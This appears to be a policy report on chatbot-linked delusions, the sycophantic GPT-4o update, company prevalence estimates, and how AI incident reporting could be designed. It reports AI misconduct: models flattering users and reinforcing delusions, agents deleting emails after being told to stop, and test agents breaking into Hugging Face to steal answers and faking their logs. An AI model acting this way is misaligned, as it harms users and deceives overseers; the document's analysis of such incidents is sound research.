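| Reddit posts, and press articles about them | By May 2025 |
| OECD monitor | 20 May 2025 |
| AI Incident Database | June or July 2025 |
| OpenAI's published estimate | 27 October 2025 |
| Study of psychiatric records (Denmark) | 20 November 2025 |

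Incident 1106 covers multiple people in a single entry. One is an accountant who reportedly misused ketamine on ChatGPT's advice, and another is a man whom police killed after he asked ChatGPT to reconnect him with an "AI entity". The entry also includes several people who were committed to psychiatric hospitals and others whom chatbots told to stop taking their medication.

More lawsuits followed. The parents of Adam Raine, who died in April 2025 after discussing suicide with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. So did the estate of a woman whose son killed her after months of conversations with the chatbot, a case listed in the AI Incident Database. These claims are allegations until a court decides them. But unlike most Reddit posts by worried relatives, a lawsuit can put complete conversations on the record.

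### What OpenAI's tests missed

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, which told users what they wanted to hear. It validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began releasing this version on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday the company had noticed a problem and changed the model's instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

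OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem. The new version did well on automated tests of behaviour, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, so a model that was too agreeable to well-meaning ones could pass. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with other users'. Those who received it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

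An A/B test that measures whether people like a chatbot will not reveal that it flatters them too much. OpenAI had introduced the same problem into training by adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a later study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, similarly found that users gave more thumbs-up than average to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs or decisions. Ratings collected inside the product can therefore make this kind of harm look like good performance.

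Users' complaints helped expose within days a problem that the tests had missed. OpenAI says it was also watching internal signals, so it is unclear how much the public posts added. The episode is weak evidence that posts can reveal rare harms. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and any of them could have noticed the change in its tone. A delusion that developed in one user in 100,000 would have been far harder to detect.

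The update cannot explain all the delusions either, because some started before it. The Utah complaint dates from March, and another complaint to the FTC describes a conversation on 11 April that left a user in Washington State unsure what was real. The memory change may also have contributed. OpenAI said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. Because both changes came in the same month, their effects cannot be separated using users' accounts of when their delusions began.

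### OpenAI searches its conversations

The New York Times later reported that OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress when the first accounts appeared. OpenAI had done so by October and published the results in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The numbers of people below assume 800 million weekly users, as the Australian Psychological Society did in its calculation.

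| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap because one person can show more than one sign. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what such conversations look like, checked the guides with outside clinicians, and used them to estimate how common the signs were in recent traffic. This active surveillance provides the denominator that posts lack.

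It is still only an estimate of something rare, and OpenAI warns that the numbers may change substantially as its methods improve. The company says it had to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases. If 0.07% is the raw share of users flagged, and the system wrongly flags 5 in every 10,000 users who show no such signs, then false alarms would make up 0.05% of all users, and the number of people with real signs would fall from 560,000 to about 160,000. Missed cases would raise the number. OpenAI published neither the precision nor the recall, so outsiders cannot correct for false alarms or missed cases.

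The post also leaves out how often ChatGPT answered these users badly, which would be the most useful figure for judging harm. OpenAI reports that its latest update cut undesired responses in difficult mental-health conversations by 65%, but without the starting rate, that could mean a drop from 40% of responses to 14% or from 2% to 0.7%. On a deliberately hard set of test conversations, 92% of the new model's responses met the company's standard, up from 27%, but OpenAI says that error rates on those tests do not represent ordinary use. The standard itself is somewhat uncertain, since clinicians who judged the responses agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

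OpenAI promised to include emotional reliance and non-suicidal emergencies in its standard safety tests for future models, but it did not promise to repeat the estimates regularly. Researchers writing in October 2026 were still citing the figures from a year earlier.

### A second search, at Anthropic

Sharma and colleagues did something similar with 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment", meaning that a conversation leaves someone with false beliefs about reality, or with judgements or actions that do not fit their own values. A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Software then grouped and summarised similar cases so the researchers could study patterns without reading private conversations.

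The model classified 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 of the 1.5 million, as posing a severe risk of distorted beliefs. In some, Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution with words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". In others, it assured people that they were prophets or gods. Claude most often reinforced such beliefs by agreeing with what the user already thought, and it rarely invented them outright.

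The similarity between OpenAI's 0.07% and Anthropic's 0.076% is a coincidence, because the two companies counted different things. OpenAI counted users who showed signs of illness, whatever ChatGPT replied. Anthropic counted conversations in which Claude's replies could distort beliefs, whether or not the user was ill, and its "severe" category also includes fabricated information. Anthropic's rate also would not apply to other chatbots, because it depends on what people use Claude for. About 40% of the Claude conversations concerned software development, where fewer than 1% showed a moderate or severe risk of any kind, compared with about 8% of those on relationships and lifestyle. A chatbot that people use mainly for personal advice would probably have a higher rate.

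The researchers also looked for evidence of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, or about 720, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and some had acted on it by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. This is probably an underestimate, because the model had access only to what people mentioned in the same conversation. Most of these users still held the belief. Someone who thanks the chatbot for revealing a conspiracy will not report the chatbot to a regulator, so a reporting system that depends on the person harmed will miss nearly all such cases until the person recovers or a relative steps in.

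The ratings deserve some caution. Sharma and colleagues say that over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's. This is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a model that called every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe", the category that matters most here. The first filter also discarded about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept.

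Moderate and severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. But this trend comes from conversations that users chose to give feedback on, and the kind of user who gives feedback may have changed.

### Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission

The FTC received 93 complaints about ChatGPT in the year to about mid-2025, according to *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’*, a Gizmodo article based on a public-records request. Many were about ordinary consumer problems, such as subscriptions that were hard to cancel. Gizmodo printed eight of the more disturbing ones. A user in Virginia reported staying awake for more than 24 hours in fear of assassination after ChatGPT described surveillance and murder plots as real. A user in North Carolina believed that OpenAI had stolen a "soulprint". Gizmodo could not check any of the accounts because the FTC had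 removed names. *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools*, a FedScoop article based on a separate request, reported only about 200 complaints against several major AI companies.

The 93 complaints in a year amount to one for every 6,000 users who, by OpenAI's estimate, show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a single week. Calculated as in a drug study, the under-reporting rate would be 99.98%, but that figure would be meaningless for several reasons.

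Most importantly, OpenAI's figure is not a count of harms, because people who are already ill use chatbots too. Schizophrenia affects roughly 1 person in 300, so if ChatGPT's users had it at the same rate, about 2.7 million of them would have it. Some would show signs of psychosis in any given week even if the chatbot had no effect on them or helped them. Reports of irregular periods after vaccination posed the same problem, because irregular periods are also common without vaccination.

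The counts also cover different periods. The yearly total could be anywhere from 560,000, if the same people showed signs every week, to about 29 million, if they were different people each week. At 29 million, there would be one complaint for every 310,000 people. OpenAI has not published the actual total. Its users also live all over the world, whereas every complaint that Gizmodo printed came from the United States. Most of the 93 complaints had nothing to do with mental health, so 93 is the wrong numerator.

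A comparison like those in the drug studies would start with patients whose doctors had recorded that a chatbot made their psychosis worse, then check how many of them, or their families, had told the FTC, the company or anyone online. Even a small study could measure reporting sensitivity, the share of these cases that were reported. If none of 28 such cases had been reported, the 95% upper bound on that share would be about 10%.

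The complaints are more useful for their dates. By the end of April 2025 the FTC had received at least three, from Utah, Washington State and Virginia, about people who had lost touch with reality or could no longer tell what was real. Three reports is the usual minimum for a signal in drug monitoring. The mother in Utah complained to the FTC because she couldn't find a phone number for OpenAI. She did so months before the story was widely known, so the failure in her case was not under-reporting but that the public saw her complaint only after a journalist asked for it.

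### Trigger, amplifier or coincidence

A chatbot might trigger psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, amplify an illness that had already begun, or become the subject of a delusion without causing or worsening the illness, as television and radio did for earlier patients. Each of these could be true of different people.

Doctors' first evidence came from individual patients. The psychiatrist Keith Sakata described 12 in 2025, mostly young adults with underlying vulnerabilities, according to the Wikipedia article *Chatbot psychosis*. The same article mentions a woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she could speak to her dead brother through a chatbot. By December doctors had reported dozens of cases, according to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Suicides, and Mental Health Crises* (2025). Many of these cases have more than one plausible cause.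 *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man with drug-induced mania whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice.

Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) conducted the largest study in the United States so far, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*. They searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental-health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. They used software to find AI-related words in the notes of patients with a psychotic disorder, and two researchers read the results. The notes of 28 patients, or 0.013% of the 215,712, described a chatbot making psychosis worse.

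The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases and had brought on new symptoms in 3 previously healthy people. In 6 more cases the AI was the subject of the delusion, and one case fitted no category. This favours the amplifier theory, though the categories rest on brief clinical notes and nobody has validated them.

A second result seems to favour the trigger theory. It was the first psychotic episode for 17 of the 28 patients (61%), compared with 3 of 17 patients (18%) who had used AI only for neutral purposes such as finding recipes. But 25 of the 28 had previously taken psychiatric medication and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital, so a first psychotic episode was usually not a first illness. Doctors may also ask new patients more about their recent lives than they ask patients they have treated for years.

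Bergson and colleagues also note that 24 of the 28 interactions (86%) were recorded after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. They link this to the model's sycophancy but say that their study cannot establish cause. Growth in use would produce a similar percentage. If ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users before that date and an average of 500 million afterwards, about 83% of all use in the study period would have come after it. Doctors had also heard much more about the problem by then, so they had more reason to record it.

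The 0.013% also measures something different from OpenAI's estimates, so the two do not "converge" as the researchers suggest. It is the share of psychiatric patients with a chatbot blamed in their notes over more than three years, whereas OpenAI's 0.07% is the share of all users who show signs in one week for any reason. The Vanderbilt figure probably understates the problem, since chatbots appear in notes only when somebody brings them up.

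Tests on the chatbots themselves provide clearer evidence, but only about how the models respond. Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London gave five models the same simulated conversations with a person in psychosis. Grok, GPT-4o and Gemini often reinforced the delusions, while Claude and GPT-5.2 responded more safely, according to OECD's *AI Chatbots Found to Reinforce Delusions and Encourage Harmful Behavior* (2026). Because the simulated user was the same each time, the differences must come from the models. The study involved no patients, so it cannot show that anyone became ill. The OECD's software still classed it as an incident that had "directly led to harm".

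A Stanford-led team analysed nearly 400,000 messages from the chatbot conversations of only 19 users, about 21,000 each, and found that chatbots often reinforced delusional thinking, according to OECD's *Stanford Study Finds AI Chatbots Encouraged Self-Harm and Reinforced Delusions* (2026). Logs this long can show whether the delusion or the chatbot's encouragement came first, but not what would have happened to the same person without a chatbot.

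Amplification is the best supported of the three explanations. Direct evidence shows that some models encourage delusions, and months of encouragement probably makes some people's illness worse. The evidence that chatbots trigger psychosis in healthy people is much weaker and consists of a few cases. Coincidence probably accounts for a large share of the users in OpenAI's estimate. *The Parallel Consultation*, however, concludes that the existing evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

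### What could settle it

More posts would do little to settle whether chatbots cause mental-health crises. Posts describe people who became ill while using a chatbot, but not those who used one just as heavily and stayed well, or those who became ill without one. Families can also now use the label "AI psychosis" to explain episodes they might once have blamed on stress or cannabis. Posts and transcripts did show how the chatbots were behaving, and that was enough reason to make them less sycophantic before anyone had settled the causal question.

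Comparing heavy users with light ones would be better, but long nights with a chatbot can be an early symptom of mania, because a person entering mania sleeps less and talks more. Heavy users would then have higher rates of psychosis even if chatbots were harmless. Researchers would need dated logs linked, with consent, to medical records to check whether heavy use began before the first symptoms.

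Assigning users at random to different versions of a chatbot avoids this problem, and OpenAI already does so in its A/B tests. The three theories predict different results. If chatbot use only coincides with illness, a less sycophantic version should make no difference. If chatbots amplify illness, the less sycophantic version should make episodes shorter or milder, but the same number of people should fall ill. If chatbots trigger illness, fewer people with no earlier symptoms should fall ill under the less sycophantic version.

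The test would need about 620,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 0.07% and 0.084% of users. OpenAI could run a test this large, since the two groups together would make up about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, but a "small number" of testers would be far too few. It would be wrong to give anyone a version that the company expects to be harmful, but the company could introduce a safer version to a random half of users first and compare the two halves. It would also have to follow what happened to people outside the chat, because a warmer chatbot may lead users to confide more, which would make it appear to cause symptoms they already had.

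## What AI incident reporting collects now and how it could be designed

OpenAI decided for itself when to search its users' conversations for signs of psychosis and how much of the results to publish. A few laws now require AI developers to report serious incidents to a government, but they cover so few harms that developers would have to report almost none of the cases people described on X and Reddit. Researchers have proposed broader systems, mostly modelled on aviation and medicine, and experience with drug-safety monitoring gives some idea of which parts would work.

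### Who has to report, and when

The EU's AI Act contains two separate reporting duties. Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, with deadlines that depend on the type of harm. Article 55 covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable ones. In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply only to a few frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful models. Illinois has passed a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

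| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Applies in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Mostly not yet |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | Yes |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes |
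| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | 72 hours | No, it starts in 2027 |

An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The reporting deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days will therefore probably bind few companies before then.

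No totals for incident reports are public yet. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the two kinds of EU report go to different authorities, and that nobody has to combine or publish them. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law. The state's first yearly summary is due on 1 January 2027, and California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists no summary as filed. At a hearing in August 2026, the chair of the state assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

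Members of the public can also report to California through the confidential portal that developers use, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Under the law, as published by Counsel Stack, the state's Office of Emergency Services "shall" review developers' reports but "may" review those from the public. The yearly summary covers only incidents that the office has reviewed, so it would omit any public report left unread. The form must also include a question about why the event qualifies as a "critical safety incident". Drug regulators ask only for a suspicion, but this is a legal question that a parent worried about a son's conversations with a chatbot is unlikely to be able to answer.

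California requires developers to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. A developer that never checks its logs may have nothing to report, which gives developers an incentive not to search for incidents.

### Which of the earlier cases would count

The EU defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. California's definition, which New York has adopted, is much narrower. Sidhu and colleagues list its four parts:

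- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident;
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

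Only the last can apply before anyone is harmed. The table applies both definitions to cases from X, Reddit and the courts, assuming the law covers the system involved. Its entries are interpretations of the wording, since no authority has ruled on whether the definitions apply to these cases.

| Case | EU definition | California definition |
|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes a user's emails after she tells it to stop | Probably not | No |
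| An agent erases a company's live systems and years of student work | Possibly, as serious harm to property | No |
| A user dies by suicide after a chatbot allegedly encouraged it | Yes, if the chatbot contributed | Probably not, unless this counts as loss of control |
| A chatbot reinforces a user's delusion, and the user goes to hospital | Yes, if the chatbot contributed | Probably not |
| An update switches an app back to sharing users' data | Possibly, as a breach of data-protection law | No |
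| Users grieve for a withdrawn model | No | No |

California's legislators were worried about catastrophes, so it's reasonable that the law doesn't cover grief and lost emails. Its handling of a more alarming event in the summer of 2026 is harder to defend. AI agents that OpenAI was putting through a cybersecurity test gained unauthorised access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the test's answers. About 700 agents took part, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. A state official told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local.

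Nobody died, so only the deception clause could have applied. It exempts tests designed to provoke deception, but this test was designed to measure hacking, so the exemption arguably did not cover the faked logs. The developer is the first to judge whether the logs showed a "materially" higher risk of catastrophe. Such wording can lead to under-reporting. In an example Wei and Heim describe, some US states exempted encrypted data from their breach-reporting rules, and companies did not report thefts in which the thieves had also taken the key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

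In September 2026, volunteers following up a report about AI agents on a dormant German wiki traced likely agent activity to at least 14 public websites, though much of it remains unconfirmed, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*. California's SB 53 did not cover the wiki episode. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). In August, Fortune (2026) had reported that the company asked California to add rules to SB 53. A voluntary framework would help, but OpenAI would still decide what it covered.

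### Learning from harm or assigning blame

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine US industries, including nuclear power, dams and pesticides, to see what could be applied to AI. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* describes seven choices involved in designing a reporting system. The right-hand column shows roughly how SB 53 handles each one.

| Choice | Main options | SB 53 |
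|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning or accountability | Mainly learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, employees, companies and others, to companies or governments | Developers and the public, to an emergency-services agency |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Safety and security |
| How far the danger got | Hazard, exposure to the hazard, near miss or harm | Mostly harm |
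| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory for developers, voluntary for the public |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
| What happens next | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | Review, possible sharing with other agencies, yearly totals |

A reporting system's goal shapes most of its other design choices. A pilot who admits to nearly landing on the wrong runway helps other pilots, but few would admit it if they expected to lose their licence. In the US, pilots therefore send these reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines and removes the names. With some exceptions, the aviation regulator can't use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

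When the US railway regulator set up a similar scheme, also run by NASA, only 23 of 800 railway companies took part. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be much more willing to join, because they compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details. Leading developers do exchange some information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), their agreement covers security flaws, threats to models and dangerous capabilities. The agreement is limited to national security and public safety, so it leaves out most of what users complain about.

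*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, makes a more definite proposal, in which developers would have to report a short list of severe events and everyone else could report whatever they liked. The list would start narrow, so that trivial reports did not overwhelm agencies, and would grow as the agencies learned. Agencies that already run reporting systems would handle AI cases in their own fields, so a failure in a medical device would go to the FDA. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that California's approach grew out of the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which also favours mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users.

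These proposals agree on a good deal, but they differ on how much developers should have to report. Some researchers cited by Sidhu and colleagues would make developers report every incident and near miss. The California report suggests excusing developers from some mandatory reporting if they test thoroughly before release and publish a summary. I think this exemption would be a mistake, because incident reports are most useful for the harms that tests miss. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o, for example, passed the tests that OpenAI used to approve it.

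Gailmard and colleagues emphasise that anonymous or confidential channels encourage people to come forward. Wei and Heim are more cautious, because nobody can ask an anonymous reporter follow-up questions. The best choice depends on who is reporting. An employee who exposes an employer may need anonymity, whereas the mother in Utah who complained about ChatGPT had been looking for a phone number and presumably wanted an answer. A confidential system, in which the agency knows the reporter's name but doesn't publish it, would suit most users.

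Liability is the hardest of the three disagreements. Gailmard and colleagues suggest a "safe harbour" that would protect companies that report promptly and openly from punishment, unless they have been wilfully negligent. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. The survey measured intent, though, and doctors also say they support reporting side effects that they then don't report. Wei and Heim also cite evidence that mandatory reporting works. Laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by about 10%, possibly because companies took more care.

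A broad safe harbour could also hide evidence. Lawsuits are one of the few ways complete chatbot conversations have become public. A narrower protection could keep the company's report out of court while leaving the conversations available to victims' lawyers.

### A report button with the conversation attached

In a European Commission poll cited by Wei and Heim, consumers with a faulty product told the shop or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% of the time and a government agency 10% of the time. A government portal for AI incidents will therefore miss most harms, even with a good form. A report button inside the chatbot would reach far more people, but the company would have to be required to pass serious cases on to the government. The button could also attach the company's own record of the conversation, which the user can't alter.

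The main drawback is noise. If 1 in 10,000 of ChatGPT's 850 million weekly users pressed the button each week, OpenAI would receive 85,000 reports. At five minutes each, reading them would take about 180 people working full time. A language model could sort them first, but as on Reddit, even a small error rate could make the serious cases hard to find among minor complaints.

Manipulation is easier to limit. Someone could coax a chatbot into a shocking answer and report only that answer, so the button should send the whole conversation. Organised campaigns such as #keep4o could inflate the number of reports, so analysts should also count how many people sent them.

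Privacy needs more care because a conversation about a relative's illness reveals medical details the relative has not agreed to share. Users should be able to review what they are sending and remove parts of it, with each removal marked. Relatives should also be able to report without attaching a conversation, since people with delusions are unlikely to press the report button themselves.

### A short form that records the model version

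Like a drug report, an AI incident form could ask for only four things: a way to contact the reporter, the product and model version, the date, and what happened. SB 53 also requires only four items: the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. It does not require the model version.

Sidhu and colleagues describe longer forms, including a proposal to collect technical documents about the model and its training data, and an OECD framework that covers how autonomous the system was and whether several systems interacted. Investigators would want all of this information, but users could supply hardly any of it. Lack of time already keeps many health professionals from reporting side effects, and a long form would put off users too. The company can add the technical details later.

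Even the shortest form should include the model version, because a model can change while its brand name stays the same, as happened with the sycophantic GPT-4o. Analysts could then treat each version as if it were a separate drug.

| | Reports of delusions | Reports of other problems |
|---|---|---|
| New version | 40 | 960 |
| Earlier versions | 20 | 1,980 |

The reporting odds ratio is (40 × 1,980) / (960 × 20), or about 4.1, with a 95% interval from 2.4 to 7.1, which would justify an investigation. If the reports didn't record the version, the analyst would have 60 reports of delusions among 3,000 and nothing to compare them with. News coverage of delusions after the release could produce the same ratio, so somebody would still have to read the reports.

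Users often don't know which version they are using, and a company may be testing several at once. The software should therefore fill in the version field automatically, perhaps with a code that only the company and the regulator can interpret. That would protect trade secrets with little burden on anyone. The main drawback of a short form is that many reports will have too little detail to assess without a follow-up call.

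### Near misses

Near misses are far more common than harm. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18% minor or temporary harm, and fewer than 1% major harm. By another estimate, there are up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. If that ratio held for AI, a fault that hurts ten people a year would also cause up to 3,000 near misses, and some of these warnings would probably come before the first injury.

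Many of the agent failures described on X were near misses because the user had a backup or noticed in time. Developers would not have to report these under the EU's or California's definition of an incident, except where the deception clause applies.

It is hard to define a near miss. Almost any wrong answer about medicine could have hurt someone who believed it, so requiring a report of every near miss would be unworkable. The AI Incident Database counts an event as a near miss only if something outside the system prevented the harm, and that rule would work here. It would include a case where a user stopped an agent halfway through deleting her files, but not a wrong answer that nobody acted on.

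A developer who reports a near miss, such as an agent almost erasing a hospital's records, also makes an admission that a lawyer could use if a later agent does erase records. A safe harbour makes most sense for near misses, because there is no victim whose claim it could block. Near-miss reporting is usually voluntary in other industries, and Wei and Heim find broad agreement that people who report their own near misses should not be punished for it. However, a voluntary system would make the most open company look like the most dangerous one, so publishing league tables would be unwise.

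### Screening the channels a company runs

Under Module VI of the EU's pharmacovigilance guidance, drug companies have to check regularly for suspected side effects on websites, social media pages and other digital channels that they own, pay for or control. They don't have to search the rest of the internet, but if they come across a possible case there, they have to assess whether to report it. ICH E2D(R1), an international guideline for drug companies, makes much the same distinction.

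That line is sensible, given how poorly broad screening of Twitter and Facebook worked in the WEB-RADR project. For an AI developer, the equivalent channels would be its support mailbox, its official forum, the comments under its posts and the text people enter when they give an answer a thumbs-down. The cost of software is no longer much of an obstacle. It was about six cents per hundred posts in the Reddit study by Rowe and colleagues. Checking the software's false alarms by hand would cost far more.

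Chatbot conversations take place on a channel that the developer runs, so the drug rule, read literally, would make developers screen every private conversation for possible harms. Medicine has no equivalent problem, because taking a drug doesn't produce a conversation that the company can read. It would be better to limit the duty to messages that people addressed to the company, and to treat searches of private conversations as a separate power with stricter conditions.

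Developers could also avoid the duty by closing their forums or making their support address hard to find, so the rule would have to require a working reporting channel too. Since 2023, China has required providers of generative AI to give users a way to report problems, according to Wei and Heim.

### Publishing how much people use AI

Gailmard and colleagues list the lack of usage data among the unresolved problems of their proposal. Calculating any rate of harm requires this data as the denominator. Developers already have the figures, and a useful minimum would be to report the number of users and conversations each month, broken down by model version, country and broad type of use.

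The breakdown by type of use matters because risk varies so much between uses. Anthropic found far more risk in conversations about relationships than in those about software, so if more programmers started using Claude, the overall rate of risk would fall even if Claude had become no safer for anyone else.

Monthly totals raise few privacy concerns, provided that no group is small enough to identify individuals, but they reveal commercial information and companies can manipulate them. Suppose 30 serious harms occur in 100 million conversations, a rate of 0.3 per million. If the company also counts 900 million automated requests that no person reads, the rate falls to 0.03 per million. A regulator would have to define a conversation before anyone could compare two companies, and agents that work for hours on a single instruction would need a separate unit.

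### Searching the logs

Suppose thirty people post that a chatbot told them to double the dose of a medicine. The posts can't show whether this happened thirty times or thousands. A regulator asks the developer to search a random sample of one million of that month's billion conversations, and the search finds no cases.

By the rule of three, the true rate is probably below 3 per million, which still allows up to 3,000 cases in a billion conversations. If the thirty posts described every case, a search of this size would have found none 97% of the time. The result therefore rules out a common failure but can't distinguish a very rare failure from one that affected thousands of people. The table shows what larger searches could do.

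| Conversations searched, with no cases found | Upper bound on cases in a billion | Chance of finding at least one if there were 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3,000 | 3% |
| 10 million | 300 | 26% |
| 100 million | About 30 | 96% |

Restricting the search to relevant conversations would help more than enlarging it. If 1% of conversations concern medicines, all the cases should be among those 10 million. If a random sample of one million of them contained no cases, the upper bound would fall from 3,000 to about 30. If the sample contained 40 cases instead, the estimate for the whole month would be about 400, and the thirty posts would represent at most 7.5% of those cases. AI currently lacks this kind of measurement of how many cases of a particular harm people mention in public.

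These figures assume that the search finds every case in the sample. If it misses half of them, the first upper bound doubles to 6,000. The regulator could check this by secretly adding 100 invented examples to the sample and counting how many the search finds. It should also ask the thirty people for permission to look up their conversations. These would show whether the failure was real and what pattern to search for.

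An outside authority is needed because a company under suspicion has reasons to keep an investigation narrow. OpenAI let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigate the Hugging Face attack, but only for the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked, according to Mission Local. They produced a useful report within the limits the company had set.

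The power to demand searches would be the most intrusive of these options. Users share medical questions, confessions and business secrets with chatbots, and would reasonably object to officials reading them. The regulator could instead define what counts as a case, have the company run the search on its own machines and receive only the counts. A few independent checkers would still have to read some of the flagged conversations, with names removed. The regulator could also reasonably be required to have several credible reports of the same failure before any search, so that one viral post could not trigger a search of everyone's logs.

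Companies might respond by keeping fewer records. Wei and Heim note that firms sometimes document less when they fear that lawyers will use the documents against them. A minimum storage period would prevent this, but longer storage also exposes users to leaks and hackers. Developers have no logs at all for some models that people download and run on their own computers, so investigators would have to rely on what users chose to save, report or post.
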